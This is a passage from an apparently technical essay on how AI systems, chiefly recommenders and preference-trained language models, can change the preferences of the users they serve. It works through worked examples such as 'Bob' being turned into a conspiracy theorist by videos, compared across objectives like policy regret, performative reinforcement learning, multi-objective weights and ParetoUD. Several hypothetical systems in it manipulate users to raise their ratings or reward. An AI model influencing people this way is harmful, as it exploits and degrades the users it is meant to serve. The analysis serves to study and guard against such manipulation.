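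With a very simple learner, Bob's fate can depend on luck. Suppose the system remembers only the last rating for each action, picks the action with the higher one, and tosses a coin when they are equal. It first tries each action once. Doing nothing earns 10, then a video earns −100 and converts Bob. The system goes back to doing nothing, but influenced Bob also rates that at −100, so the two actions are tied. If the system then does nothing twice in a row, it gets a 10 and never shows another video. If it shows two videos in a row, it gets a 100 and never stops showing them. Bob ends up left alone with probability 2/3 and a permanent conspiracy theorist with probability 1/3. Average regret goes to zero in both cases. The problem started when the test video changed Bob, but a designer who assumed that change was exogenous would regard that video as a measurement.

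The designer could instead put θ in the state, which gives the stationary two-state MDP of real-time reward. The best long-run average is then 100 per step, which the system earns by showing videos forever. Against that benchmark, inaction has a regret of 90 at every step, while constant influence has a total regret of 200. Judging by regret, the designer would now conclude that leaving Bob alone was the mistake.

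Some non-stationary models do allow rewards to respond to the agent. Fei and colleagues divide time into fixed-length episodes and let an adversary choose each episode's rewards after seeing all the earlier episodes. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning under General Function Approximation* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2023) does the same. In one of Fei and colleagues' examples, a person teaches a robot by giving it rewards that depend on how quickly it is improving. But both papers compare the agent in each episode with the best policy for the rewards actually given in that episode. They don't account for the rewards that would have been given if the agent had behaved differently, although work on policy regret and performative learning does.

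### Rating each step as Bob would have, left alone

A designer can also make the reward exogenous by construction. In what Carroll and colleagues call the natural shifts objective, the ratings for step t come from the reward functions that the person would have held at t if the system had always done nothing. The system maximises

E[ Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | always do nothing) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

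The inner sum averages over the selves the person might naturally have become by step t, weighted by their probabilities. Those weights depend on the time step, not on the system's actions, so the designer could in principle write out the whole schedule of rewards before switching the system on. Carroll and colleagues trace the idea to two papers from 2022, one of them the study of recommender systems that used random recommendations as its baseline. The idea is attractive because people change even without AI, and the initial reward objective would hold them to what they wanted on the first day.

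If Bob starts out natural, he would have stayed natural, so natural Bob rates every step and the scores are the same as under initial reward. Dynamic regret becomes a useful measure again, because the system can no longer change the benchmark.

| Total dynamic regret over H steps | Reward functions Bob actually had | θ in the state | Natural shifts schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | 0 | 90H | 0 |
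| Always show videos | 110 | 200 | 110H |

The objective also prevents the permanent lock-in that initial reward causes when Bob starts out influenced. Left alone, he would recover after one step, so the schedule uses influenced Bob's ratings for the first step and natural Bob's for the rest. The best plan is one video and then nothing, for a score of 100 + 10 + 10 = 120. This plan still influences Bob, because the video keeps him a conspiracy theorist for one step longer than if he were left alone. During that extra step he wants another video but doesn't get one, because the schedule uses the ratings of a natural Bob who doesn't yet exist.

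In that case, the system gains nothing by changing Bob's beliefs. It shows the video because the schedule rewards videos on the first day, and the effect on Bob is incidental. Such side effects can do lasting harm. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a recommender can show news or clickbait. Users rate clickbait higher at first, but it leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations, and their later ratings fall. Carroll and colleagues count showing news as doing nothing, so a user's natural evolution never includes disillusionment, and the schedule scores every step by the ratings of a user who still trusts the service. The disillusioned user's lower ratings never count, so the optimal policy is to show clickbait throughout. Real-time reward does count them, and over a long enough horizon it favours news until the last step. The natural shifts objective also fails in the paper's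 example of a would-be poet, whom the assistant pushes into a life he comes to dislike.

An agent can also gain from influencing θ because θ affects what people do. In the soup-making game described earlier, the human player comes to prefer whichever job they have just done, and then plans according to that preference. Carroll and colleagues consider a player who initially cares only about the score and about delivering plates. On the way back across the kitchen, the player could drop an onion into a pot with almost no extra effort. This would help the score, but it would also make onions more appealing, and the player might then settle into a routine with fewer deliveries. A robot that maximises the initial reward would therefore block the player from the onion. If the player would have gone on preferring plates without the robot, the natural shifts schedule is identical to initial reward,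 so the robot has the same reason to block the player. Even when fixing the ratings in advance prevents the robot from gaining better ratings by changing a person, it can still have a reason to change them because their behaviour would change too.

The averaging in the formula causes another problem. Suppose instead that Bob's friends had a 40 per cent chance of converting him by a certain day without the system's help. Under the schedule, inaction on that day would then score 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34 and a video would score −0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 100 = −20. The system would therefore show the video, even if Bob had resisted his friends and was still natural.

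Carroll and colleagues also note that a designer who uses this objective gives up on helping people change for the better. An AI tutor would have to satisfy the student as they would be if they had never come to enjoy mathematics. The objective is also hard to apply in practice, because once the system has changed someone, engineers can't ask the unchanged person for ratings and have to estimate them from a model or from other people.

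### Drifting preferences in language-model training

Developers of language models face changing preferences too. Most of them train on comparisons in which someone has marked one of two responses as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model on these comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. If people's preferences change during data collection, ordinary DPO treats the disagreement between old and new comparisons as random error.

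Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply exponential forgetting to this problem. Their method, non-stationary DPO, minimises

−Σ_i γ^{k_i} · log σ( τ log[π(a_i | x_i) / π_ref(a_i | x_i)] − τ log[π(a′_i | x_i) / π_ref(a′_i | x_i)] )

For comparison i, x_i is the prompt, a_i the preferred response and a′_i the rejected one. π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference copy, τ controls how far π may move from π_ref, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The new part is γ^{k_i}, where k_i is the comparison's age and γ is slightly less than 1. With γ = 0.95, which Son and colleagues used in several experiments, a comparison's weight halves about every 14 time steps.

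They also prove a bound for a simple class of models, where a variation budget B limits how far the best model's parameters move. The shortfall in reward at the current date is of the order d · B^{1/2} · n^{−1/4}, where n is the number of comparisons and d is the number of features. The usual rate with fixed preferences is n^{−1/2}. Halving the shortfall therefore takes sixteen times as many comparisons, rather than the four times needed when preferences are fixed.

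Son and colleagues tested the method by training the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on datasets they built with known drift. In one dataset, the labels moved gradually from American survey opinions to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil over 100 time steps. The method predicted the final preferences more than 60 per cent of the time, against about 55 per cent for methods that ignore time. Adding the date to the prompt didn't help much. In other datasets, the labels switched abruptly from one automated judge to another. The method's advantage was up to 20 percentage points when the switch came late and affected most of the labels. With no drift, the method did as well as ordinary DPO.

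These results are good evidence that forgetting works when the change comes from outside, as Son and colleagues assume it does. They attribute drift to "external factors" such as social influence, and in their experiments the drift follows a script that the model can't alter. They compare their approach with two of Carroll and colleagues' objectives. It resembles privileged reward, which evaluates everything with one chosen reward function, because they choose present preferences as the ones that matter. It also resembles initial reward, because the finished model will serve future users according to those users' past preferences.

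Suppose a video service trained on 100 days of Bob's comparisons, and the service itself had changed his preferences halfway through. Ordinary DPO would give the two Bobs equal weight. Discounting older comparisons with γ = 0.95 would give influenced Bob about 93 per cent of the weight. That would be a sensible correction if Bob had changed his mind for reasons of his own, but here it would train the next model to satisfy the preferences that the last one produced. The timestamps are the same in both cases, so the developer would need other information to tell them apart, such as how much each person had used the service.

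Other methods try harder to preserve what the model has already learned. *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (2025), a survey, describes an early example, Continual Proximal Policy Optimization, which adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback to evolving preferences. *LifeAlign* (2025) fine-tunes a model on new preferences while protecting its earlier behaviour. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), another survey, summarises the general approach as a loss for current preferences plus a penalty for moving away from previously aligned models. The penalty would slow the service's drift towards influenced Bob, but it would also slow its adaptation to a welcome change of mind just as much. All three papers treat the drift as coming from outside the model: the first cites evolving societal values, the second users and social norms, and the third regulations, cultural norms and newly discovered failures.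 *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which lists changing preferences as an open problem, also cites shifting norms and individual preferences.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) comes closer to Bob's situation, because it allows a person's judgements to shift as they gain experience, encounter new contexts or adopt new goals. Some of that experience could be with the model itself. The method uses response times to help infer a person's current reward function, since the time someone takes to choose an option is evidence of how strongly they prefer it. This might reveal that influenced Bob is very keen on the videos, but it wouldn't reveal how he became so keen on them.

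A theorem in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) is less restrictive about the cause of the change. It covers preferences that differ at every training step and doesn't require them to be independent of the models that training produces. It implies that no single fixed policy would have won much more than half of its comparisons, on average, against that sequence of models. But the theorem evaluates the fixed policy under the same sequence of preferences. If the models had turned their users into conspiracy theorists during training, a policy that never mentioned conspiracies would still be judged by those conspiracy theorists.

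## Do models of policy-caused change already solve the problem?

Several lines of earlier research study environments that change because of what the agent does, and Bob's case fits them well. An engineer can use their models to predict that the videos will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. But the engineer still has to decide which version of Bob should supply the ratings, and the usual definitions of a good policy use the version that the policy produces.

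### Passive and active change

*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of research on agents that never stop learning, classifies changing environments by what drives the change. It calls exogenous change passive, endogenous change active, and a mixture of the two hybrid. If z is the agent's current task, passive change follows a rule p(z′ | z), while active change follows p(z′ | s, a, z), which also depends on the state s and the agent's action a. The second rule is nearly the transition function of a DR-MDP if z is replaced with θ. According to the review, a clear majority of experiments in the field assume passive change, although hybrid change seems most typical of real applications.

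*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy robot to show why the cause of a change in rewards matters. Each day the robot does a job either by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors, which lowers all later rewards by a small factor. An agent that treats the wear as independent of its actions runs every day, because running gives a higher reward than walking on any given day. If each run cuts later rewards by 5 per cent, a robot that always runs has a higher total reward than one that always walks for the first ten days, and a lower total from the eleventh. The running robot's total never reaches 200, however long it works.

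Chandak and colleagues estimate a policy's future performance, including the effect of the changes it would cause. They first estimate the reward the policy would have received on each past day. Then they estimate how that reward would have changed from day to day if the robot had been following the policy all along. Without the second step, walking could appear to get worse over time when the decline was due only to the robot running in the old data. The method assumes that the way these changes happen is fixed, so that a policy's recent performance is enough to predict its next performance.

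They name product recommendation, where users' preferences may change through their interactions with the system, as one application. The robot's owner wants the job done quickly whether the motors are new or worn, so a forecast of the wear helps the owner, but Bob's preferences themselves depend on what the agent does. An agent that ignores its own influence and takes the best action for the day will leave him alone, since natural Bob prefers inaction and inaction keeps him natural. Chandak and colleagues score each episode by the reward function in force during that episode, which in Bob's case amounts to real-time reward. Under that objective, a better forecast of its influence leads the agent to limit wear on the robot's motors, but in Bob's case it leads the agent to change his preferences.

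### Comparing with what would have happened

Dynamic regret, the measure that gave inaction a perfect score, compares the agent with alternatives under the reward functions that occurred. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, criticise regret measures of this kind. In their model, a player repeatedly chooses actions and an "adversary", which need not be hostile, determines the losses. The loss in round t is f_t(x₁, …, x_t), so it can depend on everything the player has done. Standard regret compares the player's actual loss with f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, y), where X₁ to X_{t−1} are the player's real past actions and y is the alternative action. This comparison assumes a strange situation in which the adversary responds to one sequence of actions while the player secretly plays another.

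Standard regret can also make bad behaviour look good. Suppose one action makes the next loss 1, the maximum, whatever the player does next. A player that keeps repeating this action will do terribly, but its regret will stop growing because every alternative is assigned the same loss of 1. Arora and colleagues say such an algorithm is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) agrees that standard regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary adapts.

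Their replacement, policy regret, compares the player's loss with the loss it would have had if it had followed the alternative from the beginning:

E[ Σ_t f_t(X₁, …, X_t) ] − min_y Σ_t f_t(y, …, y)

For Bob, we can calculate policy regret with rewards instead of losses. Constant influence would have earned 100H − 200 and inaction earns 10H, so from three steps on, inaction has a policy regret of 90H − 200, which is 70 at three steps and 700 at ten. Constant influence has a policy regret of zero over the same horizons. Policy regret therefore reverses the ranking given by dynamic regret, which favoured inaction. Policy regret is the more sensible measure because it correctly accounts for the ratings Bob would have given the videos if he had been influenced. But it does not represent natural Bob's opinion of becoming someone who would give those ratings.

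Arora and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every adversary with unlimited memory. For any algorithm, there is some action y that it plays first with probability p > 0. Suppose the adversary sets every loss from the second round on to 1 if the player started with y, and to 0 otherwise. The expected loss over T rounds is then about pT, while a player who stuck to any other action would have had zero loss. Standard regret is zero, because nothing the player does after the first round affects the losses. Some people may resemble this adversary. If one piece of clickbait would permanently destroy someone's trust in a service, a service that knows nothing about that person in advance can't safely find this out.

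The problem becomes solvable if the losses depend only on the present action and the last m actions. The player can then repeat each action for a batch of more than m rounds and learn only from the batch's average loss. After the first m rounds of a batch, the loss depends only on the action being repeated. With finitely many actions, this method can keep policy regret over T rounds growing no faster than about T^{2/3}, so the average regret per round goes to zero as T grows.

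Batching, or trying each action for several days in a row, works on Bob because his memory lasts only one step. The simple learner, which remembers the latest result for each action and picks the better one, ended up leaving Bob alone with probability 2/3 when it tried each action for a single day. If it tries each for ten days instead, doing nothing averages 10 and showing videos averages 80 (one day at −100 and nine at 100), so the learner always ends up showing videos forever. The same happens with any batch of three days or more.

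Recent work extends these ideas to harder settings. In *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics* (2026), past actions move a hidden state that affects later rewards. If the effect of each action fades geometrically, an agent can plan well using only a window of recent actions. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) defines policy regret for an adversary that responds to the player's last m policies. It compares the player with the best fixed policy, evaluating each fixed policy under the response it would eventually have produced. If we treat Bob's ratings as the response, the policy of always influencing him is evaluated with influenced Bob's ratings from the first day. This removes natural Bob's −100 from the comparison and raises the regret of leaving him alone to 90H.

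### Predictions that change what they predict

A parallel line of research began with forecasting. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that affect the outcomes they are about. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the name comes from the philosophy of language. Someone who says "I apologize" performs the apology by saying so.

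Let φ stand for the settings of a predictive model and D(φ) for the distribution of data that appears once people start using it. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that it produces:

PR(φ) = E_{Z ∼ D(φ)} [ ℓ(Z; φ) ]

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data this one produces, so retraining on those data would change nothing. In general, neither property implies the other.

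Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between stable and optimal models with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the forecast probability of heads is 1/2 + φX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εφX, where ε is the strength of the forecast's effect. With squared error as the loss, the stable model has φ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has φ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and X = 1, the stable model forecasts a 72.2 per cent chance of heads, which is also the true probability. The optimal model forecasts 75 per cent, while the true probability is 72.5 per cent. Its forecast is slightly wrong, but its expected loss is lower because the forecast makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

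Perdomo and colleagues mention that recommendations shape preferences, so a viewer could change in a similar way. A service that predicts clicks could lower its error by making its viewers more predictable. In this framework, though, the loss function stays the same and only the data change. For example, the bank wants accurate forecasts both before and after its customers respond.

### Stable and optimal policies for Bob

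In Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, the rewards can change too. Deploying a policy π produces an MDP with its own reward function r_π and transition probabilities P_π. Let V(π′ | π) be the total discounted reward that π′ would earn in the MDP produced by π. Then

- π is performatively stable if V(π | π) ≥ V(π′ | π) for every policy π′;
- π is performatively optimal if V(π | π) ≥ V(π′ | π′) for every policy π′.

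Stability and standard regret both evaluate an alternative policy in the environment that another policy produced, whereas optimality and policy regret evaluate it in the environment it would have produced itself.

In an example from the paper, an agent has two actions, a and b. If it plays a with probability q, the reward is 1/2 − εq for a and 1/2 + εq for b. Since b has the higher reward whenever q > 0, the only stable policy is always to play b, which gives a reward of 1/2 per step. The optimal policy plays a with probability 1/4 and gives an average reward of 1/2 + ε/8. It does better because playing a, though it gives less reward itself, raises the reward for b.

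Bob's case fits this form if each policy runs long enough for its effect on him to settle and the system can't observe which version of Bob it is serving.

| Reward per step | System does nothing | System shows the videos |
|---|---|---|
| After a long period of inaction | 10 | −100 |
| After a long period of videos | −100 | 100 |

Both constant policies are stable, because each is the best response to the version of Bob that results from it. Constant influence is the performative optimum, because it earns 100 per step in the environment it produces, while inaction earns only 10 in its own.

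A third stable policy shows a video at random on about 35 per cent of days (11 in 31). The two actions then have the same average rating, −29, so retraining gives no reason to change the policy. This is the worst of all the policies that show videos with a fixed probability. If engineers start with fewer videos than this and retrain on Bob's average ratings, the system ends up showing none, while if they start with more, it ends up showing only videos.

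Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable policy if engineers add a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. The required penalty grows with how strongly the environment responds to the policy, and Bob responds very strongly. As the penalty increases, the retrained policy gets closer to showing him videos half the time, where his average rating is −22.5.

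In practice, stability is easier to check than optimality, because an engineer needs to know little about the alternative policies. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that checking for optimality means comparing a model with every other model on the data that each would produce. For Bob's video service, the engineer would have to find out how Bob would rate the videos after they had converted him.

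Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, treat stable policies as second best and give an algorithm for reaching an optimal one. It estimates how small changes to the deployed policy affect total reward, then adjusts the policy to increase it. Their guarantee requires a bonus for random behaviour that is large relative to the environment's response. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) had instead bounded the distance between stable and optimal policies. Moving from a stable policy to an optimal one may well be an improvement for a driverless car whose behaviour changes how pedestrians behave, but for a service that has so far left Bob alone, it would mean converting him.

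### Looking more than one step ahead

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for DR-MDPs and argue that performative prediction can represent only one of them, myopic reward, which scores each action by its immediate result. They give the reason that performative prediction covers only a single time step. A firm trains its algorithm to do well on the next outcome, even though its choices affect users for much longer. Carroll and colleagues see reinforcement learning as the more natural tool, because an agent trained over many steps already takes the person's adaptation into account.

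Other researchers had already begun to remove this limit. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020), the population's response depends on its present state as well as on the newest model, since some groups take longer than others to get the information and resources they need to respond. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) lets the MDP at each deployment depend on the new policy and the previous MDP, so that users of a recommender system or a chatbot can adapt gradually. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) lets the data depend on the whole history of deployed models.

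These papers largely answer the complaint about the horizon, but they don't help natural Bob. Rank and colleagues judge a policy by its reward in the limiting MDP, the one the environment approaches if the policy stays in place. Bob is already a conspiracy theorist in that limit, so constant influence is worth 100H over H steps without discounting. The final reward objective, in which the last Bob rates the whole history, gives the same total. Real-time reward would at least have counted natural Bob's objection to the first video.

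*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) removes another restriction, that the environment must respond smoothly to the policy. If the agent picks its policy at random from a suitable mixture, it can come close to stability however abruptly the rewards change. Changes in the transition probabilities are harder and can leave a gap that no algorithm can close with the feedback Mandal considers. In the long-run version of Bob's example, only his ratings change, so the stronger guarantee applies. The algorithm, Hedge, gradually moves probability towards the actions that have done best so far. If it starts by showing Bob videos half the time, which is above the tipping point, it moves towards always showing them.

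Since r_π can be any function of the policy, a designer could set it to natural Bob's ratings for every π, which would make inaction optimal. The notation can also express how one Bob rates the policy that produces the other. For example, V(influence | inaction) uses natural Bob's rating of −100 per step for constant videos. But this research uses such values to check whether a policy is stable, not to decide whether changing Bob was acceptable, and it takes r_π to be whatever reward the environment gives after deployment.

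*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) comes closer to separating the two issues. In defining endogenous change, it notes that the reward may be only a proxy for what the designer wants. Deployment can then make the two diverge. This account would be enough for a designer with an independent goal, such as keeping Bob well informed. Influenced Bob's high ratings would be a measurement error, and the designer would need only a good model of how the videos cause it, much as the robot's owner needs a good model of wear. But if the designer's goal is to give Bob what he wants, there is no independent goal to check the ratings against, and the designer must still choose between the two Bobs even with a perfect forecast of both.

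## Are changing preferences just several objectives at once?

A designer who can't decide between the two Bobs could try to serve both. Multi-objective reinforcement learning offers ways to compare policies when goals conflict, without first reducing those goals to one number. Bob's two sets of ratings fit this model, but only as fixed standards that apply every day, whichever Bob is present.

### A vector of rewards

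A multi-objective MDP has the same states, actions and transitions as an ordinary MDP, but its reward function gives each transition a list of n numbers, one for each objective. So each policy π has a list of expected total rewards, V^π = (V₁, …, V_n). One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto efficient if no other policy dominates it. There are usually many such policies, and the model doesn't rank them.

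To pick one, the designer needs a scalarisation function f(V, w), which uses a list of weights w to turn the list of totals V into a single number. The simplest is the weighted sum w₁V₁ + … + w_nV_n. Carroll and colleagues compare choosing a scalarisation function to choosing U in a DR-MDP, since both require a value judgement.

Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, explain why designers don't always weight the objectives first and then solve an ordinary MDP. For example, a transport system may have to balance journey times against pollution when the price of pollution credits changes daily. Planners can compute in advance a set of policies that includes the best one for any price, then choose from the set each day. In other cases nobody can state the weights. A committee may be unable to put a number on a scenic view that a new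 train line would spoil, but may still be able to choose between finished plans.

Separate objectives also make an agent's choices easier to understand. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical robot that has smashed a vase. With one combined reward, its owner might learn only that swerving would have lowered the expected total by 3.451. With separate objectives, the owner could learn that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point, and could then disagree with the trade-off.

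Letting the user choose from a set of finished plans works well for the committee, because the transport system doesn't change the members' preferences. Bob's choice depends on when the designer asks him, because watching a video changes his preferences. Natural Bob, asked at the start, will choose to be left alone, while influenced Bob, asked after a video, will choose more videos.

### Bob as two objectives

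If natural Bob's ratings are one objective and influenced Bob's ratings are the other, doing nothing earns (10, −100) at every step and a video earns (−100, 100). Over three steps, the totals depend only on the number of videos.

| Videos shown in three steps | Natural Bob's total | Influenced Bob's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | −300 |
| 1 | −80 | −100 |
| 2 | −190 | 100 |
| 3 | −300 | 300 |

All four rows are Pareto efficient, because each extra video loses 110 points by natural Bob's ratings and gains 200 by influenced Bob's. If natural Bob's ratings have weight w and influenced Bob's have weight 1 − w, an extra video changes the weighted sum by 200 − 310w. Doing nothing throughout is best if w is above 200/310, or about 0.65, and showing videos throughout is best if w is lower. If w equals 200/310, all the plans tie, so no weight makes a compromise the only best plan.

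Equal weights favour the videos, but only because influenced Bob's ratings cover a wider range. Halving all his ratings would leave his preferences unchanged but lower the threshold to 100/210, or about 0.48, so equal weights would favour inaction.

The threshold here is the same at every horizon because the designer sets influenced Bob's share in advance and the system's actions can't change it. Under real-time reward, a longer horizon gives influenced Bob more days on which his ratings count, so the optimal choice switches from inaction to influence at a horizon of three steps.

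### Averages and single lives

With a weighted sum, it makes no difference whether the designer averages over chance before or after applying f. With other functions it can matter a great deal. If G is the list of totals for one complete history, the two criteria are

- scalarised expected returns: f(E[G])
- expected scalarised return: E[f(G)]

Hayes and colleagues illustrate the choice with a commuter who cares about both cost and comfort. The commuter may be content if the two balance out over a year of journeys, or may want a reasonable balance on each journey.

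Suppose Bob's designer wants to protect both Bobs from a very bad result, and so lets f be the lower of the two totals. A policy that shows three videos with probability 11/31, and none otherwise, gives each Bob an expected total of about −87, which is the best achievable value of f(E[G]). But whichever happens, one of the Bobs gets −300, so E[f(G)] is −300, the worst possible value. Showing exactly one video scores −100 under both criteria and is the best plan under E[f(G)].

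The second criterion seems more suitable for Bob, since he lives through only one history. Carroll and colleagues use this form too, maximising the expected value of U(ξ). It makes planning harder, because the value of a reward can depend on what the agent has already collected. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain deal with this by deriving a version of the standard planning equation that accounts for the time and the rewards accumulated so far.

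### What fixed weights leave out

Carroll and colleagues give two reasons why a DR-MDP is not just a multi-objective MDP. One is that a multi-objective MDP keeps no record of which reward function the person held at each step. In Bob's case, any plan with two videos in three steps has the totals (−190, 100). Under real-time reward, the order matters:

| Plan, with Bob natural at the start | Totals for the two objectives | Real-time reward |
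|---|---|---|
| Nothing, video, video | (−190, 100) | 10 |
| Video, video, nothing | (−190, 100) | −100 |
| Video, nothing, video | (−190, 100) | −300 |

The last plan always does what Bob dislikes that day. No function of the two totals can distinguish it from the others.

Their other reason is that the selves whose ratings should count may depend on what the agent does. If the system leaves Bob alone, influenced Bob never exists, but the multi-objective model still counts his −300 against that plan. For given weights, the model's best plan also doesn't depend on θ. With equal weights, the system would show natural Bob videos every day even if he could never come to enjoy one. With a weight of 0.7 on natural Bob, it would never show a video, even to a Bob who had been a believer for years.

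A designer can fill both gaps by adding θ to the state and splitting each objective by which Bob is present. This gives four objectives, such as "natural Bob's ratings on days when he is influenced". Real-time reward gives a weight of 1 to each Bob's ratings of his own days and 0 to the rest. Multi-objective notation can therefore express this case, as can an ordinary MDP with a large enough state. But the designer has to know already that which Bob is rating and which Bob is present are separate facts.

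### Can the agent move the weights?

The weights in a multi-objective problem need not be fixed, and researchers have studied changing weights for two decades. In *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005) let the weights vary with time. There are infinitely many possible weights, but a small number of policies may be enough to cover them. Their agent stores such a set, picks a suitable policy whenever the weights change, and keeps improving it. They tested the method on network routing and on a version of Buridan's ass, the donkey that can't choose between two piles of hay. In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2019) extended the approach to problems that need neural networks.

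Bob's set would contain two policies, always doing nothing and always showing videos, and the agent would switch between them as his weight crossed 0.65. This is convenient if something other than the agent moves the weight. Hayes and colleagues call such preferences "external". In their example, a commuter's priorities change because of an important meeting or a travelling companion. In the transport example, the market sets the price of pollution, though a big enough transport authority could move that price by buying credits.

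Suppose the weight on natural Bob's ratings starts at 1, halves with each video, and stays the same when the agent does nothing. An agent that picks the best stored policy for the current weight will leave Bob alone. But one accidental video would reduce the weight to 0.5, below the threshold, and the agent would then show videos forever. An agent that plans ahead, scoring each step by the weight at that step, would show videos even without an accident. Constant videos would earn −100, 0, 50, 75 and 87.5 over the first five steps, totaling 112.5, compared with 50 for inaction.

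*Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Preferences* comes closer to a DR-MDP, because it models how preferences between tasks change and includes them in an enlarged state space for planning. If actions can also affect the preference weights, the model becomes a DR-MDP with the weights as θ. Scoring each step by the current weights is then real-time reward.

Developers who train language models on human feedback may not choose the weights. They usually pool comparisons from many people. Carroll and colleagues cite a result that, under certain assumptions, this pooling ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every rival they rank below it. With two options, the Borda count is a majority vote. If the voters were Bob on different days, the system would learn to leave him alone whenever natural Bob had supplied more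 than half the comparisons, no matter how strongly natural or converted Bob felt. A system that converted Bob early in the data collection would therefore change the weights in its own training.

### Changes that no self would reject

Carroll and colleagues propose an objective that borrows Pareto efficiency but needs no weights. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total of policy π when the self with parameter θ rates every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

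EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(always do nothing) for every reachable θ

The ParetoUD objective selects any policy that meets this condition and is not dominated by another policy that meets it. The condition comes from game theory, where a deal is "individually rational" if no participant would do better by staying out. A policy of always doing nothing trivially meets the condition, so there is always at least one candidate.

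In the paper's one-step example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system can persuade Taylor to do either or leave things as they are. While undecided, Taylor would be equally happy with either career, but once persuaded, Taylor prefers the chosen one. The following ratings, chosen for illustration, fit that description.

| | Stay stuck | Become a cook | Become a teacher |
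|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck Taylor | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Cook Taylor | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Teacher Taylor | 0 | 5 | 10 |

No option is best for all three selves, so the case is normatively ambiguous. But they all rate staying stuck lowest, so both careers pass the test. Since neither career dominates the other, ParetoUD allows the system to encourage either one. ParetoUD needs no common scale because it compares each self's ratings only with that self's other ratings. Multiplying cook Taylor's ratings by a hundred would make cooking win under an equally weighted sum, but it would not change what ParetoUD allows.

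For Bob, ParetoUD allows only inaction. Showing a video at any step, even with a small probability, lowers natural Bob's expected total below the 30 he would get from being left alone. Influenced Bob would gain from the videos, but that can't outweigh natural Bob's loss. ParetoUD still allows only inaction if Bob starts out influenced, so it also avoids the lock-in that initial reward would cause. But Diana, the tired woman on the couch, has the same payoffs as Bob, so ParetoUD would never let the AI trainer nudge her to exercise.

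Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the objective is conservative. It gives a veto to every self the system could bring about, including selves that will never exist. If teacher Taylor would rather be stuck than cook, the system may not encourage cooking, even if Taylor would otherwise have become a contented cook and never taught a class. A more persuasive system can bring about more selves, so it may face more vetoes.

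The verdict also depends on the baseline. Suppose Bob's video service already shows conspiracy videos every day, and its engineers treat that as "doing nothing". Influenced Bob gets 300 from this baseline and would lose 200 for each video the service removed, so he would veto any change. Both constant policies are Pareto efficient, and whichever one the engineers use as the baseline is the only policy that passes.

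ParetoUD can also be too permissive. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and he rates his situation at −1. An assistant can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three units and drinks two. The original Charlie would rate drinking two units at 0. Anxious Charlie rates it at −5, because he is worried and missing his new target, but he would rate drinking one unit even lower. Both selves therefore approve of the extra water. Carroll and colleagues list making Charlie anxious as an optimal policy under ParetoUD, and mark it as hard to assess. Under real-time reward, the assistant would leave him alone, because he rates his situation at −5 with the influence and −1 without it.

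### Pettigrew's average of selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew studied cases like Charlie's before DR-MDPs existed. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he asks which values a person should use in decisions that will change their values, such as whether to become a parent. In *Nudging for changing selves* (2022), he applies his answer to nudges, which steer people by how a choice is presented, without removing any options.

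Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges, proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects would judge themselves better off afterwards, provided they were thinking clearly and had all the evidence. Under this test, converting Bob would be legitimate, since influenced Bob is glad of the videos. One fix is to require approval both before and after the nudge. Pettigrew argues that this fails if each self judges only by the values it holds at the time, and gives a numerical example of two people deciding whether to adopt a child.

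| | Value of remaining child-free | Value of being a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
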